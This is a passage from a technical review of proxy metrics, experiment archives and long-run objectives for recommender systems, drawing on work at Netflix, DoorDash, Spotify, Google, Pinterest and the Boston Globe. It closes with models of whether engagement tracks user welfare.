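The Netflix researchers also examined a method that rescales the data so that the noise is equal in every direction, then fits a line. In simulations, this method was more precise than subtraction when every effect went through the short-run measures, but it could be badly wrong when some did not. Subtraction stayed accurate in both cases, and Netflix uses it to develop proxy metrics. Its product teams work independently and invent their own measures, so a simple model they can all fit gives them a common way to judge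 how much each measure matters to the company.

### Proxy quality

Once analysts have separated true effects from noise, they can assess how useful a proxy metric will be in a new test. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) define proxy quality as the correlation, across tests, between the *estimated* effect on the proxy and the *true* effect on the north star. They use the estimated proxy effect because that is all a team sees, and the true north star effect because that is what the team wants to change.

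Let N be the true effect on the north star and P the true effect on the proxy. The team observes P + e, where e is noise unrelated to the true effects. The noise adds nothing to the covariance with N, but it does add to the variance of the estimate, so

proxy quality = cov(N, P) / √(var(N) × (var(P) + var(e)))

Dividing the top and bottom by the standard deviations of N and P gives

proxy quality = corr(N, P) / √(1 + var(e)/var(P))

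The numerator measures how well the proxy's true effects track the north star's. The ratio in the denominator compares the noise in one test with the typical spread of true effects, so it is small for a sensitive measure. The noise variance is proportional to 1/n, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

Suppose proxy A has a correlation of 0.9 with the north star and a noise ratio of 8, and proxy B has a correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.5625. A's quality is 0.9/√9 = 0.30, and B's is 0.5/√1.5625 = 0.40. The team should use B, although A is much more closely related to the north star. With 16 times as many users, the noise ratios fall to 0.5 and 0.035, and A becomes the better proxy, with a quality of 0.73 to B's 0.49. The two are equally good when the test has about 2.8 times the original number of users.

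Proxy quality also gives the chance of getting the direction right. If the effects follow a normal distribution and average zero, an estimate with quality q has the same sign as the true north-star effect with probability

½ + arcsin(q)/π

This is 63% for B in the small test and 76% for A in the large test, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These figures cover every test, including the many in which the true effect is close to zero and the sign matters little.

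A team can also combine proxies. Suppose that the true effects of A and B have a correlation of 0.45, that their noise is unrelated, and that the team scales both proxies so that their true effects have the same spread. In the small test, the best combination puts 22% of the weight on A and 78% on B, and its quality is 0.47. In the large test, it puts 67% on A and 33% on B, and its quality is 0.77. Both combinations do better than either proxy alone.

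Finding these weights is the same mathematical problem as choosing investments with the highest return for their risk. The covariance with the north star corresponds to the return, and the variance of the combined estimate corresponds to the risk. Combining two proxies that nearly duplicate each other therefore gains a team little, just as an investor gains little by holding two shares that always move together.

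### Sensitivity against agreement in 307 tests

Tripuraneni and colleagues tried their method on 307 past tests of a recommender system. They assumed that the true effects in all the tests came from one normal distribution, and estimated its covariances after allowing for the known noise in each test. Allowing for noise matters because the noise in many candidate proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome. In an artificial example in the paper, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but shared noise raises the correlation between the estimates to 0.53.

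They compared their combination with an older approach from *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Richardson, Zito and colleagues, 2023), which treats sensitivity and directional agreement as separate goals. An analyst plots each candidate measure by its sensitivity and agreement. A measure is Pareto optimal if no other candidate improves on it in one respect without being worse in the other. The team can then choose among the optimal measures.

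In the results below, sensitivity is the share of tests in which the measure changed significantly. The proxy score measures agreement between the proxy and the north star. It is the number of tests in which both moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they moved significantly in opposite directions, scaled so that 1 is the best score. The older combination used the weights with the highest proxy score. All the figures come from tests that the researchers did not use to choose the weights.

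| Measure | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Older combination | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Single metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Single metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Single metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

On these figures, a team could discard metric 3, because both combinations are more sensitive and agree better with the north star. It could also discard metric 1, because the older combination has the same proxy score and three times the sensitivity. The Pareto approach does not settle the choice between metric 2 and the new combination, because metric 2 reacts twice as often but agrees much less with the north star. Proxy quality combines sensitivity and agreement into one number, and the new combination scores higher on it.

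The new combination's lead over the older one is modest. The proxy score can also make a proxy look better than it is, because it compares the proxy with the *estimated* effect on the north star in the same users, and the two share noise. A quality of 0.302 is also low in absolute terms. By the formula above, it corresponds to getting the sign right in about 60% of all tests. Even with the best of these measures, a team that launched every change with a positive estimate would make many wrong decisions. Requiring a significant result would reduce those errors but miss more good changes.

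### Blending a proxy with the north star

Some north-star metrics are available by the end of the test but are too noisy to use alone. A subscription service knows which of its members have cancelled, for instance, but most changes have too small an effect on cancellations to detect. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes that teams decide on a weighted average of the two estimates:

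blended effect = a × (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on north star)

The team launches a change if the blended effect is significantly above zero. The best a is the one that gives the largest expected gain in the north star from this rule. For large enough tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

[Λ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n]⁻¹ Γ

As before, Λ is the covariance of the measures' true effects, and Ω is the covariance of the measures across users. Γ lists the covariance of each measure's true effects with those of the north star, and z is the significance threshold in standard errors. The team scales the weights to add up to one.

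This is a regression of the north star's true effects on the true effects of both measures, with a penalty for noise. Without the penalty, the regression would put all the weight on the north star, because its true effects are their own best predictor. As n grows, the penalty shrinks and the weight shifts towards the north star. A stricter significance threshold makes z larger, which favours the more precise measure.

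In Chou's simulations, true effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the proxy and 0.1 on the north star, with a correlation of 0.8. Across users, the two measures have variances of 25 and 16 and a covariance of 8. The threshold is z = 1.645, so 1 + z² is about 3.71. With 2,000 users per group, the formula has to invert the matrix

| | Proxy | North star |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1.0927 | 0.1096 |
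| North star | 0.1096 | 0.0693 |

and Γ is (0.08, 0.01). The weight on the proxy is then proportional to 0.0693 × 0.08 − 0.1096 × 0.01 = 0.0044, and the weight on the north star to 1.0927 × 0.01 − 0.1096 × 0.08 = 0.0022. The proxy gets about 0.67 of the total. With 20,000 users per group, the same calculation gives it about 0.11.

Even in the larger test, the proxy still has slightly more influence on decisions than the north star. Its weight is only 0.11, but its effects are typically ten times as large. A typical true effect adds about 0.11 to the blended score through the proxy and 0.09 through the north star.

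The blend gave higher returns than either measure alone at every size Chou simulated, from 1,000 to 20,000 users per group. The simulations also show that larger tests can produce *more* false positives when launch decisions rely on a proxy alone. Many changes with no effect on the north star still have a real effect on the proxy, and a larger test detects that effect more reliably. With the values above, a proxy-only rule would launch about 34% of all changes that have no effect on the north star with 2,000 users per group, and 45% with 20,000. A rule based on the north star alone would launch 5% of them at either size.

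Chou finds that the better a team's proxy, the more tests it should run and the smaller each should be. With ordinary significance thresholds, each additional user in a test adds less to the expected return than the one before, so a team with spare users should start another adequately sized test instead of enlarging its current ones, provided the next idea is as promising as the last.

Chou applied the rule to 15 tests at Netflix with 50 changed versions. The north star was plays, and the proxy was clicks, which usually come before a play. About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks and only about 25% on plays. The relationship between the two hardly changed after sample splitting, so shared noise was not a serious problem in these tests. The best weights varied a good deal with the size of the test:

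| Users per group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (the median) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

The blend had the highest expected return at every size in the data, followed by clicks alone and then plays alone. However, these returns were calculated from a model whose covariances come from the same 15 tests, not measured in launches that followed the rule. The rule helps a team choose between clicks and plays, but plays are themselves an early measure, and the rule does not establish how well they predict the outcomes Netflix ultimately wants, such as keeping its subscribers.

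### Comparing launch rules

Teams also need a rule for deciding which tested changes to launch, including how significant a gain has to be and what to do when two measures disagree. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, compare rules by their cumulative returns, the estimated total gain in the north star if a company had used a given rule for all its past tests.

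Applying a decision rule to each past test and adding up the measured effects of the winners exaggerates the rule's gains. Suppose a test compares two changes that have no effect, and the estimate for each has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The better-looking change will appear to gain 0.56 on average. Over 100 such tests, a rule that always launches the apparent winner will appear to gain about 56, when the true gain is zero. This bias is called the winner's curse, and adding more tests of the same size increases the false total.

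A proxy can suffer from the winner's curse even if nobody looks at the north star when choosing the winner, because shared noise links the two. If true effects are normal and average zero, a rule that launches every change with a positive estimate on the proxy has a true return proportional to

Λ₁₂ / √(Λ₂₂ + 2Ω₂₂/n)

where 1 stands for the north star and 2 for the proxy. This is proxy quality multiplied by the spread of true north-star effects, so the proxy with the best quality also gives the best return under this rule. The obvious calculation replaces Λ₁₂ with Λ₁₂ + 2Ω₁₂/n. In the main settings of the paper's simulations, which have a million users per group, these two terms are equal and the calculation doubles the true return. With smaller groups, it preferred a proxy whose true effects had almost no relationship to the north star's.

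Chou, Gray and colleagues instead divide each test's users at random into several parts. They hold out one part, apply the rule to the others to choose a winner, and measure the winner's effect on the north star in the held-out part. They repeat this until each part has been held out once. The estimate is slightly too low because each choice uses data from fewer users. With ten parts, each choice still uses 90% of them, so the underestimate is usually small.

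At Netflix, the researchers used this method on 123 tests of changes such as improved recommendations. They compared three rules:

- launch the version with the largest significant gain in the old proxy
- launch the version with the largest significant gain in a new proxy
- launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, provided that its gain in either proxy is significant

The either-proxy rule looked far better than the rule that used only the new proxy in the obvious calculation, but the two were about equal after sample splitting. Both did better than the old rule. The total gain in the north star would have been an estimated 33% larger under the either-proxy rule than under the old rule, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. Netflix adopted the either-proxy rule and had calculated the new proxy for 257 tests by February 2025.

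The 33% gain is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Changing the rule was still reasonable, because the change was easy to make and the likely gain was large. A company that required significance before switching would be assuming that its old rule deserved the benefit of the doubt. But the true gain could be much smaller than 33%, particularly if the new proxy's weights came from some of the same tests.

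### Matching a new test to similar ones

The methods so far learn one relationship from the whole archive. Hartog and colleagues instead look for past tests whose effects developed similarly to those in the new test. Their Experiment Reservoir Surrogate forecasts an effect on day 55 from the daily effects in the first three weeks.

Each of their 196 DoorDash experiments had one or more metrics, and they treated each metric's daily effects as a separate series. To forecast a new series, the method takes its effects from day 6 to day 19 and rescales them so that the shape of the path matters more than its size. It then finds the past series with the most similar paths, fits a regression that predicts their day-55 effects from their early ones, and applies that regression to the new series. The researchers chose the number of matches that best predicted past tests, up to a third of the archive,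 and it was usually about a quarter.

The method needs only the daily average effects, which a company can store cheaply and analyse in minutes. It also forecasts the long-run effect directly, without first predicting how much each user will order. This makes it less dependent on the surrogacy assumption, under which treated and untreated people with the same early behaviour have the same expected long-run outcomes. In the DoorDash data, the treatment effects were usually much steadier over time than the outcomes. Adding the control group's early averages did not significantly improve forecasts of the day-55 effect (p = 0.36).

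Some evidence suggests that matching is worthwhile. For about 1,000 series, Hartog and colleagues tested whether the 50 nearest experiments followed a different relationship from the rest of the archive. The difference was significant in about 77% of cases, compared with about 5% expected by chance if one relationship fitted the whole archive.

They then imitated real use by learning from the first 50 to 140 experiments and forecasting the next 50. They measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and result. The matching method had a lower error than two alternatives that predict the outcomes of the treatment and control groups and subtract one from the other. They could not compare it with a standard surrogate index, which requires data on individual users.

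Shared noise may have made the forecasts look more accurate than they were. If chance puts more of the frequent customers in the treatment group, that group will place more orders both in the second week and on day 55. A method that learns this pattern will predict the *measured* effect on day 55 well, including its noise, but a team cares about the effect on all its customers. The theoretical results assume that every test is large enough for such noise to be negligible. Sample splitting could address the problem, but the company would need to save the daily effects separately for each half of the users.

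The method can also match tests that look alike early on but have different long-run effects. A notification campaign and a real improvement might have similar effects for three weeks, after which only the improvement's effect lasts. Hartog and colleagues suggest matching on further information, such as the region or the type of metric. A company could also match on the type of change, though stricter matching leaves fewer past tests to learn from.

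### When new tests differ from old ones

All these methods assume that a new test resembles the tests in the archive. Tripuraneni and colleagues model each test as an independent draw from one fixed distribution of effects, as does Chou. Hartog and colleagues start from the same assumption, although with matching, only some past tests need to be relevant.

Suppose an archive consists of 90% quality improvements and 10% notification changes. Among the quality improvements, each extra point of early activity went with a gain of 0.5 points in retention, and among the notification changes it went with a loss of 0.2 points. If both kinds varied early activity by similar amounts, the average gain in retention per point of activity across the archive is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.43 points. For a new notification test that raises activity by 2 points, the forecast from the whole archive would be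 a gain of 0.86 points in retention, while the forecast from past notification changes alone would be a loss of 0.4 points.

These checks vary in how well they would detect such an error. Chou and colleagues split the users within each test, which removed the noise, but the users in both parts had seen the same changes. The study of 307 tests used a better check by leaving out whole tests, but it did not reserve the most recent ones. DoorDash's forecasts of later tests from earlier ones come closest to how a company would use the method. A larger archive had no clear advantage in principle there, because it offers closer matches but also includes older tests that may no longer be relevant.

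Adding up the returns from many tests also assumes that launching one change does not alter the value of another. If two teams each test a new way to resume a half-watched film, and each raises viewing by 1%, launching both may not raise it by 2%. Chou and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for Netflix because its tests mostly make modest changes to different parts of the service.

An archive can also become a less reliable guide once teams start to target the measures chosen from it. Schultzberg's example is a larger "like" button, which produces more likes without making anyone more inclined to stay. The archive contains few tests of such changes, so even a perfect correction for noise would not reveal the problem. A company would need to keep running some long experiments on new changes and add the results to the archive.

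Even a large archive may contain few suitable results. An archive of 10,000 two-week tests can show how clicks relate to two-week retention, but not to retention after a year. Sigerson and colleagues report that the workshop participants thought it appropriate for managers to adjust a forecast when they know how a new test differs from past ones. For example, if interviews suggest that people will tire of a feature, a manager may reasonably expect less from it than its early results and the archive imply.

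## Training recommenders on predicted long-run outcomes

The methods described so far evaluate changes that people have already built. A company can also put the long-run outcome into the objective function, so that the recommender learns to pick items that bring people back.

Long-run outcomes make poor training data, partly because, as Zinkevich noted, a return visit is hard to attribute to any single item. Recommendations also have tiny effects on these outcomes. *SWIM* (2026) describes a new way to re-rank videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese app with more than 400 million daily users. In a seven-day test on 5% of traffic, the method raised time spent in the app by 0.35% but a seven-day retention measure by only 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%). If a new ranking method changes retention this little, the effect of a single recommended video is far too small to detect.

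Designers can train a recommender for long-run outcomes in three main ways. They can reward an early behaviour that predicts that a user will return, such as saving an item. They can use a forecast of the long-run outcome as the reward and revise the forecast as data arrive. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which scores an action by its later effects as well as its immediate result. Many systems combine these methods.

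### How two podcasts change places

Spotify uses a forecast to rank podcasts that a listener has not yet tried. It scores each show by multiplying two predictions:

score = chance that the person tries the show × expected days of listening over the next 60 days, if they do

| | Chance of trying it | Days of listening, if tried | Expected days per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast A | 10% | 3 | 300 |
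| Podcast B | 5% | 12 | 600 |

A system trained on clicks ranks podcast A above podcast B, but training it on predicted listening reverses the order, even though only half as many people will try B.

*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) derives the score by simplifying a reinforcement learning approach. It assumes that recommendations satisfy people in the long run mainly by starting habits with particular items, such as a weekly show, so the value of a recommendation depends only on the two predictions above.

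This first version learned slowly. It estimated days of listening only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and used a fixed default for newer shows. If podcast B is new and the default is 5 days, B scores 250 and stays below podcast A for two months.

### Updating the forecast every day

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) extends an algorithm that McDonald and colleagues published in 2023 to solve this problem. Each listener's record has 60 entries, one per day, showing whether the person listened. The model learns from older shows how listening on different days is correlated, for example how well the first week predicts the eighth. It uses these correlations to forecast the entries for days that haven't happened yet.

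A simplified version of the calculation uses one number per show. Suppose the average show gets 5 days of listening per person, with a standard deviation of 3 days between shows. After ten days, data from podcast B's early listeners suggest an average of 12 days. This estimate has a standard error of 1.5 days, reflecting both the limited number of listeners and the 50 days still to come. The model gives the estimate a weight of 3²/(3² + 1.5²) = 0.8 and the average for all shows a weight of 0.2, so it forecasts 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6 days. Podcast B now scores 530 and passes podcast A 50 days sooner than before.

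The full method is a bandit algorithm that recommends each show with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the algorithm's expected regret, the listening lost by not always recommending the best show. Early data reduce this limit in the same proportion as they reduce the uncertainty about each show. In the example, early data reduce the standard deviation from 3 days to about 1.3. If they reduced it by the same proportion for every show, the limit would fall by about 55%.

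Simulations with listening records from 200 real podcasts gave similar results. An algorithm that rewarded only listeners' return on the second day kept choosing worse shows. One that waited for complete outcomes did about as badly until day 60. The updating algorithm did almost as well as a hypothetical one given all 60 days of data at once, but it lost this advantage when the researchers removed what it had learned from older shows.

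Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test on a home-page shelf of suggested podcasts, with hundreds of millions of users. It ranked podcasts to increase 60-day listening in both groups, so the test measured the value of learning faster. The changes below are per recommendation shown on a user's screen.

| | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners trying a show | up nearly 30% | down slightly |
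| Days of listening over 60 days | up more than 50% | up 7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | up more than 50% | up more than 10% |

The shelf showed about as many podcasts as before, so the gains came from choosing better ones. The gains are large, but they include only listening that began with a click on the shelf. Someone who takes up a new podcast may listen less to an old one, and the figures do not measure the effect on how many people kept using Spotify. After further tests, Spotify extended the method to podcast recommendations for all users.

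### Discounts at the Boston Globe

A forecast can also guide decisions about prices. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers of the Boston Globe should get a discount. The offer cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks, which costs the newspaper $15.52 if the subscriber would have stayed anyway. If the offer persuades one in ten recipients to stay an extra year, it brings in about $36 per recipient, a net gain of about $20. In the first month, though, the newspaper mostly sees lower payments.

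The first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers, of whom 806 got the discount. The researchers chose the 806 at random but gave people who seemed likely to cancel a higher chance. They then used six months of payments and reading habits to predict each person's revenue over three years, and learned a rule for choosing who gets the discount. The rule selected 21% of subscribers, and its forecast gain over offering no discounts was $40 per subscriber over three years (95% confidence interval $10 to $75).

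A second experiment, in July 2019, tested six offers on 95,000 subscribers. The new rule gave about a quarter of subscribers nothing and another quarter only a thank-you email, and it rarely used the larger discounts. Its forecast gain was $30 per subscriber ($12 to $50). The forecast gains from the two rules total between $4 million and $5 million.

Those gains are predictions from the index, so Yang and colleagues also checked the method against actual revenue 18 months after the first experiment. The rule based on the index detectably beat offering no discounts, while rules learned from one to six months of revenue alone did not. The index-based rule earned $8 less per subscriber than a rule learned from the actual 18-month revenue, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more, which is too wide to show that the two rules were equally good. An index built from only one month of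 data also failed, presumably because the discount had not yet ended, so no subscribers had reacted to the return of the full price.

Targeting tolerates more prediction error than estimating an effect does, because only the choice of offer matters. If the index predicts a gain of $40 from a discount and the true gain is $5, the newspaper is still right to offer it. If the index predicts a gain of $5 and the true effect is a loss of $5, the newspaper offers a discount it should have withheld. Errors therefore matter most when many people's true effects are close to zero.

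*Doing More with Less* predicts the time of a customer's last purchase and the rate of purchases separately. It reports that targeting on short-term signals can produce better long-run results than targeting on the long-term outcome itself. A likely reason is that predictions leave out much of the noise in the actual outcome, as they do in a surrogate index.

### Google's search for behaviours to reward

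Reinforcement learning makes it possible to credit a recommendation with later events. The system maximizes a discounted sum of rewards,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose γ is 0.9. A clickbait video that earns 1 now and nothing afterwards has a value of 1. A video that earns 0.5 now and leads to rewards of 0.4 on each of the next three occasions has a value of 0.5 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.29 = 1.47, so the system learns to prefer it.

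Including a visit months from now in the later rewards is possible in principle but impractical, as Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*. They followed 2 million light users of a large Google recommendation platform for 20 weeks, and only 2.3% became frequent users. In a longer sample, those who became frequent users took 15 weeks on average. The researchers therefore looked for behaviours in the first four weeks that predicted this change.

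Their model distinguished future frequent users from the rest with an AUC of 0.69, meaning that, given one user of each kind, it ranked them correctly 69% of the time. Within groups of users who had consumed similar numbers of items, the figure fell to between 57% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Two behaviours stood out in most of these groups: consuming a wide spread of topics and returning quickly to the home page.

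The definition of "a wide spread" mattered a great deal. As light users became frequent ones, they consumed more topics in total but fewer per item, because they also kept going back to their favourites. A system that rewarded topics per item would have pushed people away from the pattern it was meant to encourage.

They used entropy instead, which rises when a person's consumption covers more topics or spreads more evenly among them. Whenever a user consumed a recommended item, they multiplied its usual reward by e^(5 × change in entropy). For someone who has watched four cooking videos and four football videos, a first astronomy video raises entropy by 0.27 and multiplies the reward by about 3.9. Another cooking video lowers entropy slightly and multiplies the reward by 0.97. In a separate test, they multiplied an item's usual reward by 11 if the user soon came back to the home page and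 watched something properly.

Both rewards increased visits in live A/B tests. The effect of the topic reward grew during the test, and the home-page reward worked mainly for light users. These tests are much better evidence than the original search, since people who explore many topics may visit more because they have more free time. But the measure of visits in the topic test was itself a proxy for long-run visiting.

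### Recent deployments at Pinterest

Pinterest, where people save images to personal collections, has recently tried to raise retention without reinforcement learning. Its engineers found reinforcement learning hard to use across products, because it needs a lot of data and rewards designed for one product may not suit another. Instead, they added early behaviours to an ordinary ranking model, which predicts the chance of each action and ranks items by a weighted sum of those chances.

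Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, trained such a model to predict whether someone would save a Pin and then go back to it, usually within a week. Their test ran from April to June 2025 with about 12 million users per group. Saves rose by 0.9%, taps on saved Pins within a week by 1.2%, and active users by 0.1%. Detecting a 0.1% rise from a base of 50% takes about 15.7 million users per group, by the sample-size formula from the first section. Pinterest could run one such test, but it could not have compared dozens of model versions by their effect on retention.

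The new objective also changed what people saved. Saves rose most in topics people tend to revisit, such as beauty and architecture, and tended to fall in topics such as finance and health. A health tip can be useful to someone who never looks at it again, but this model had no way to reward that.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) later screened about a thousand candidate signals. It studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for what preceded a rise to at least three days a week. Clicks on Pins and light browsing across many topics were at first positively associated with that rise, but the associations turned negative once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen and for that person's usual habits. Saves and deep exploration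 stayed positive. Google's finding about variety therefore may not carry over to a system that only gets people to glance at more topics.

Pinterest went on to reward recommendations that led to saves, downloads or screenshots later in the same session. In a test on the home feed, rewarding downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and the number of weekly active users by 0.1%. The company has since extended these rewards to search, related Pins and notifications. Most of the tests lasted three to four weeks, which is too short to show whether people stayed for a year.

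### How training exploits a forecast's errors

One of Pinterest's new objectives penalized any view that lasted less than a second and led to no further action, because the team wanted the model to avoid Pins that people opened and abandoned. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period, retention and engagement declined among people who used Pinterest less often. The chance of a useful action rose sharply after about one second for frequent users, but after about half a second for the others, so the penalty had counted some of the less frequent users' promising views as failures. With a half-second limit for less frequent users, a month-long test showed positive trends in both groups.

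Even random forecast errors mislead a recommender that searches through many options. Suppose 1,000 podcasts would each get exactly 5 days of listening, and each forecast has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one day. The highest forecast will be about 8.2 days, and the system will recommend that show even though it is no better than the rest. This is the winner's curse again, and here it affects every ranking.

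Spotify's method limits this by pulling uncertain forecasts towards the average show, as it pulled podcast B from 12 days to 10.6. That works if new shows resemble old ones. A ten-part daily series, for example, could have listeners who return ten days in a row, which in older data was a sign of a lasting habit, and then stop because the series is over. The forecast would be far too high. Unlike a reward for returning on the second day, it would correct itself as days without listening accumulated, but by then the system may have recommended the series to millions of people.

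Acting on a forecast can also break the relationship it relies on, as the seven-day notifications did. Yang and colleagues give the example of newspaper sections that normally only devoted subscribers read. An algorithm that promoted articles from those sections might draw in casual readers, which would raise the forecast without making them more devoted.

### Randomized data and long-run checks

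Retraining on new data corrects forecasts that are too high more reliably than forecasts that are too low. The system often recommends an item it overrates and soon collects evidence against the forecast, but it rarely shows an item it underrates, so that error can last indefinitely. Spotify's model is partly protected because it also learns from people who find a show by searching. The general remedy, called exploration, is to choose some recommendations partly at random. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, describe this as a way to reduce uncertainty where data are sparse, though designers generally believe it makes recommendations worse in the short term. Spotify's A/B test did not include deliberate exploration.

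The Boston Globe experiments show how to add randomness where it is most useful. Yang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data from the first experiment and learned a rule from each sample. If 80% of these rules would give a subscriber an offer, that person had an 80% chance of getting one in the second experiment. When the rules largely agreed, subscribers usually got the treatment that appeared best, so most of the new evidence came from doubtful cases. If all the rules agree, the newspaper learns nothing about the alternative, so the researchers suggest setting a minimum probability for every option. They found signs that subscribers' responses had changed between the two experiments, and based the final rule on the second one alone.

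Randomized data improve the forecast, but a company still has to check whether using the forecast leads to the outcome it wants. The Globe team compared its rule with actual revenue. Six months after their test, Spotify's researchers found that the new ranking had moved recommendations away from shows that people later dropped. Pinterest discovered the harm from its penalty by measuring for longer and looking at less frequent users separately. The company also sets the weights of its long-run rewards outside the model, to try to keep immediate engagement unchanged. This makes it easier to reduce the weight of a bad reward, but it would not have prevented the penalty's harm, because the overall figures looked good.

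A holdout can catch slower damage, but it is harder to interpret when the system keeps learning. Sigerson and colleagues point out that an algorithm that retrains during a long experiment is a series of different treatments, even if no engineer changes it. If both groups' models learn from the same data, each learns partly from the other's recommendations, which makes the groups harder to compare. If each model learns only from its own group's data, a model that serves 1% of users learns from 1% of the data during the test and from all of it after launch, so users get a slightly different model from the one that passed the test.

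## Whether engagement and retention track users' welfare

Platforms usually choose retention, measured by return visits or active users, as the outcome their early measures should predict. This is reasonable if people return to services that benefit them. A long holdout can confirm that a recommender increases retention, but not that users benefit from returning.

### The case for trusting what people do

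Economists treat a person's choice of one product over other available options as evidence that the person prefers it, an approach called revealed preference. A company that relies on users' choices doesn't have to decide what is good for them. Its data also cover everyone who uses the service, not just those who answer a survey.

Retention is a more plausible measure of users' welfare than clicks, because people click on a headline before they know what is behind it, but after a month with a service they know what it is like and can stop using it.

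People also use ranked feeds much more than simpler ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, and over the next three months time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The chronological feeds also raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the usual ranking also included measures of quality, so they were not obviously better for people.

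### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform can make the same mistake even if its only goal is to make users happy, because it observes what they consume but not how they feel about it.

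In one model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of one person, who looks at items in a feed one after another. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets value v from each item while it is still interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

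The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the impulsive self keeps the person there for another p/(1 − p) items, which cost time and bring the reflective self nothing. Therefore

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

reflective self's utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, q is 0.5 and W is 1. The platform then fills its feed with items that are harder to stop looking at, a quality Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

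| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Reflective self's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | No visits | 0 |

Usage rises from two items to five while utility falls from 4 to 1. Above p = 0.8, a visit would do more harm than good, so the reflective self stops visiting. Usage therefore climbs steadily and then collapses, and it is highest for the feed that gives the user no benefit.

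Suppose the platform instead keeps p at 0 and raises q from 0.5 to 0.8 by finding items that hold the reflective self's interest. Usage again rises from two items to five, but utility rises from 4 to 10. A team that measures only the length of visits can't tell these two changes apart.

Return visits are more informative, because in this model the reflective self decides whether to visit. Suppose some users have better things to do with their time, so their W is 1.5. Raising p from 0 to 0.75 lowers their utility from 3 to −1.5, and they leave. The platform would see longer visits from fewer people, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest treating as a warning. But the users with W = 1 keep coming back after losing three quarters of their benefit, so retention reflects a loss only when it is large enough to make someone leave.

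### When engagement is a good guide

Maximizing engagement works well in the model if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Longer visits then mostly mean that people are interested for longer. If p is never above α, and the value of the content is always within β of some level v₀, the user loses at most

2β × (items per visit in the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

compared with the feed that is best for the reflective self. With v₀ = 3, α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and a best feed of two items per visit, the loss is at most 0.56, out of a utility of about 4. If α is 0.5, the limit is 3.5, and the guarantee is almost worthless.

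The condition about value matters even for people with perfect self-control. A site can lengthen visits by offering a series of instructional videos when one short video would do, much as Bing's bug increased queries by making answers harder to find.

Moreishness is not always bad, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. If v rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1 in the example above, utility is highest at p = 0.29. Engagement peaks at about p = 0.85, where utility is zero again.

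Platforms can't observe p or v directly, but they can look for signs of them. If people often leave just after a reminder to take a break, the feed was probably moreish. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish than the science. A platform can also ask people how much use they wanted. At p = 0.75, the user in the example wanted two of the five items. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing unwanted use, because people who never visit have none.

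### Four weeks without Facebook

If people's choices reliably served their welfare, giving up a service they use every day should make them worse off. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested this by randomly assigning people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. Their political views became less polarized, and they knew less about the news.

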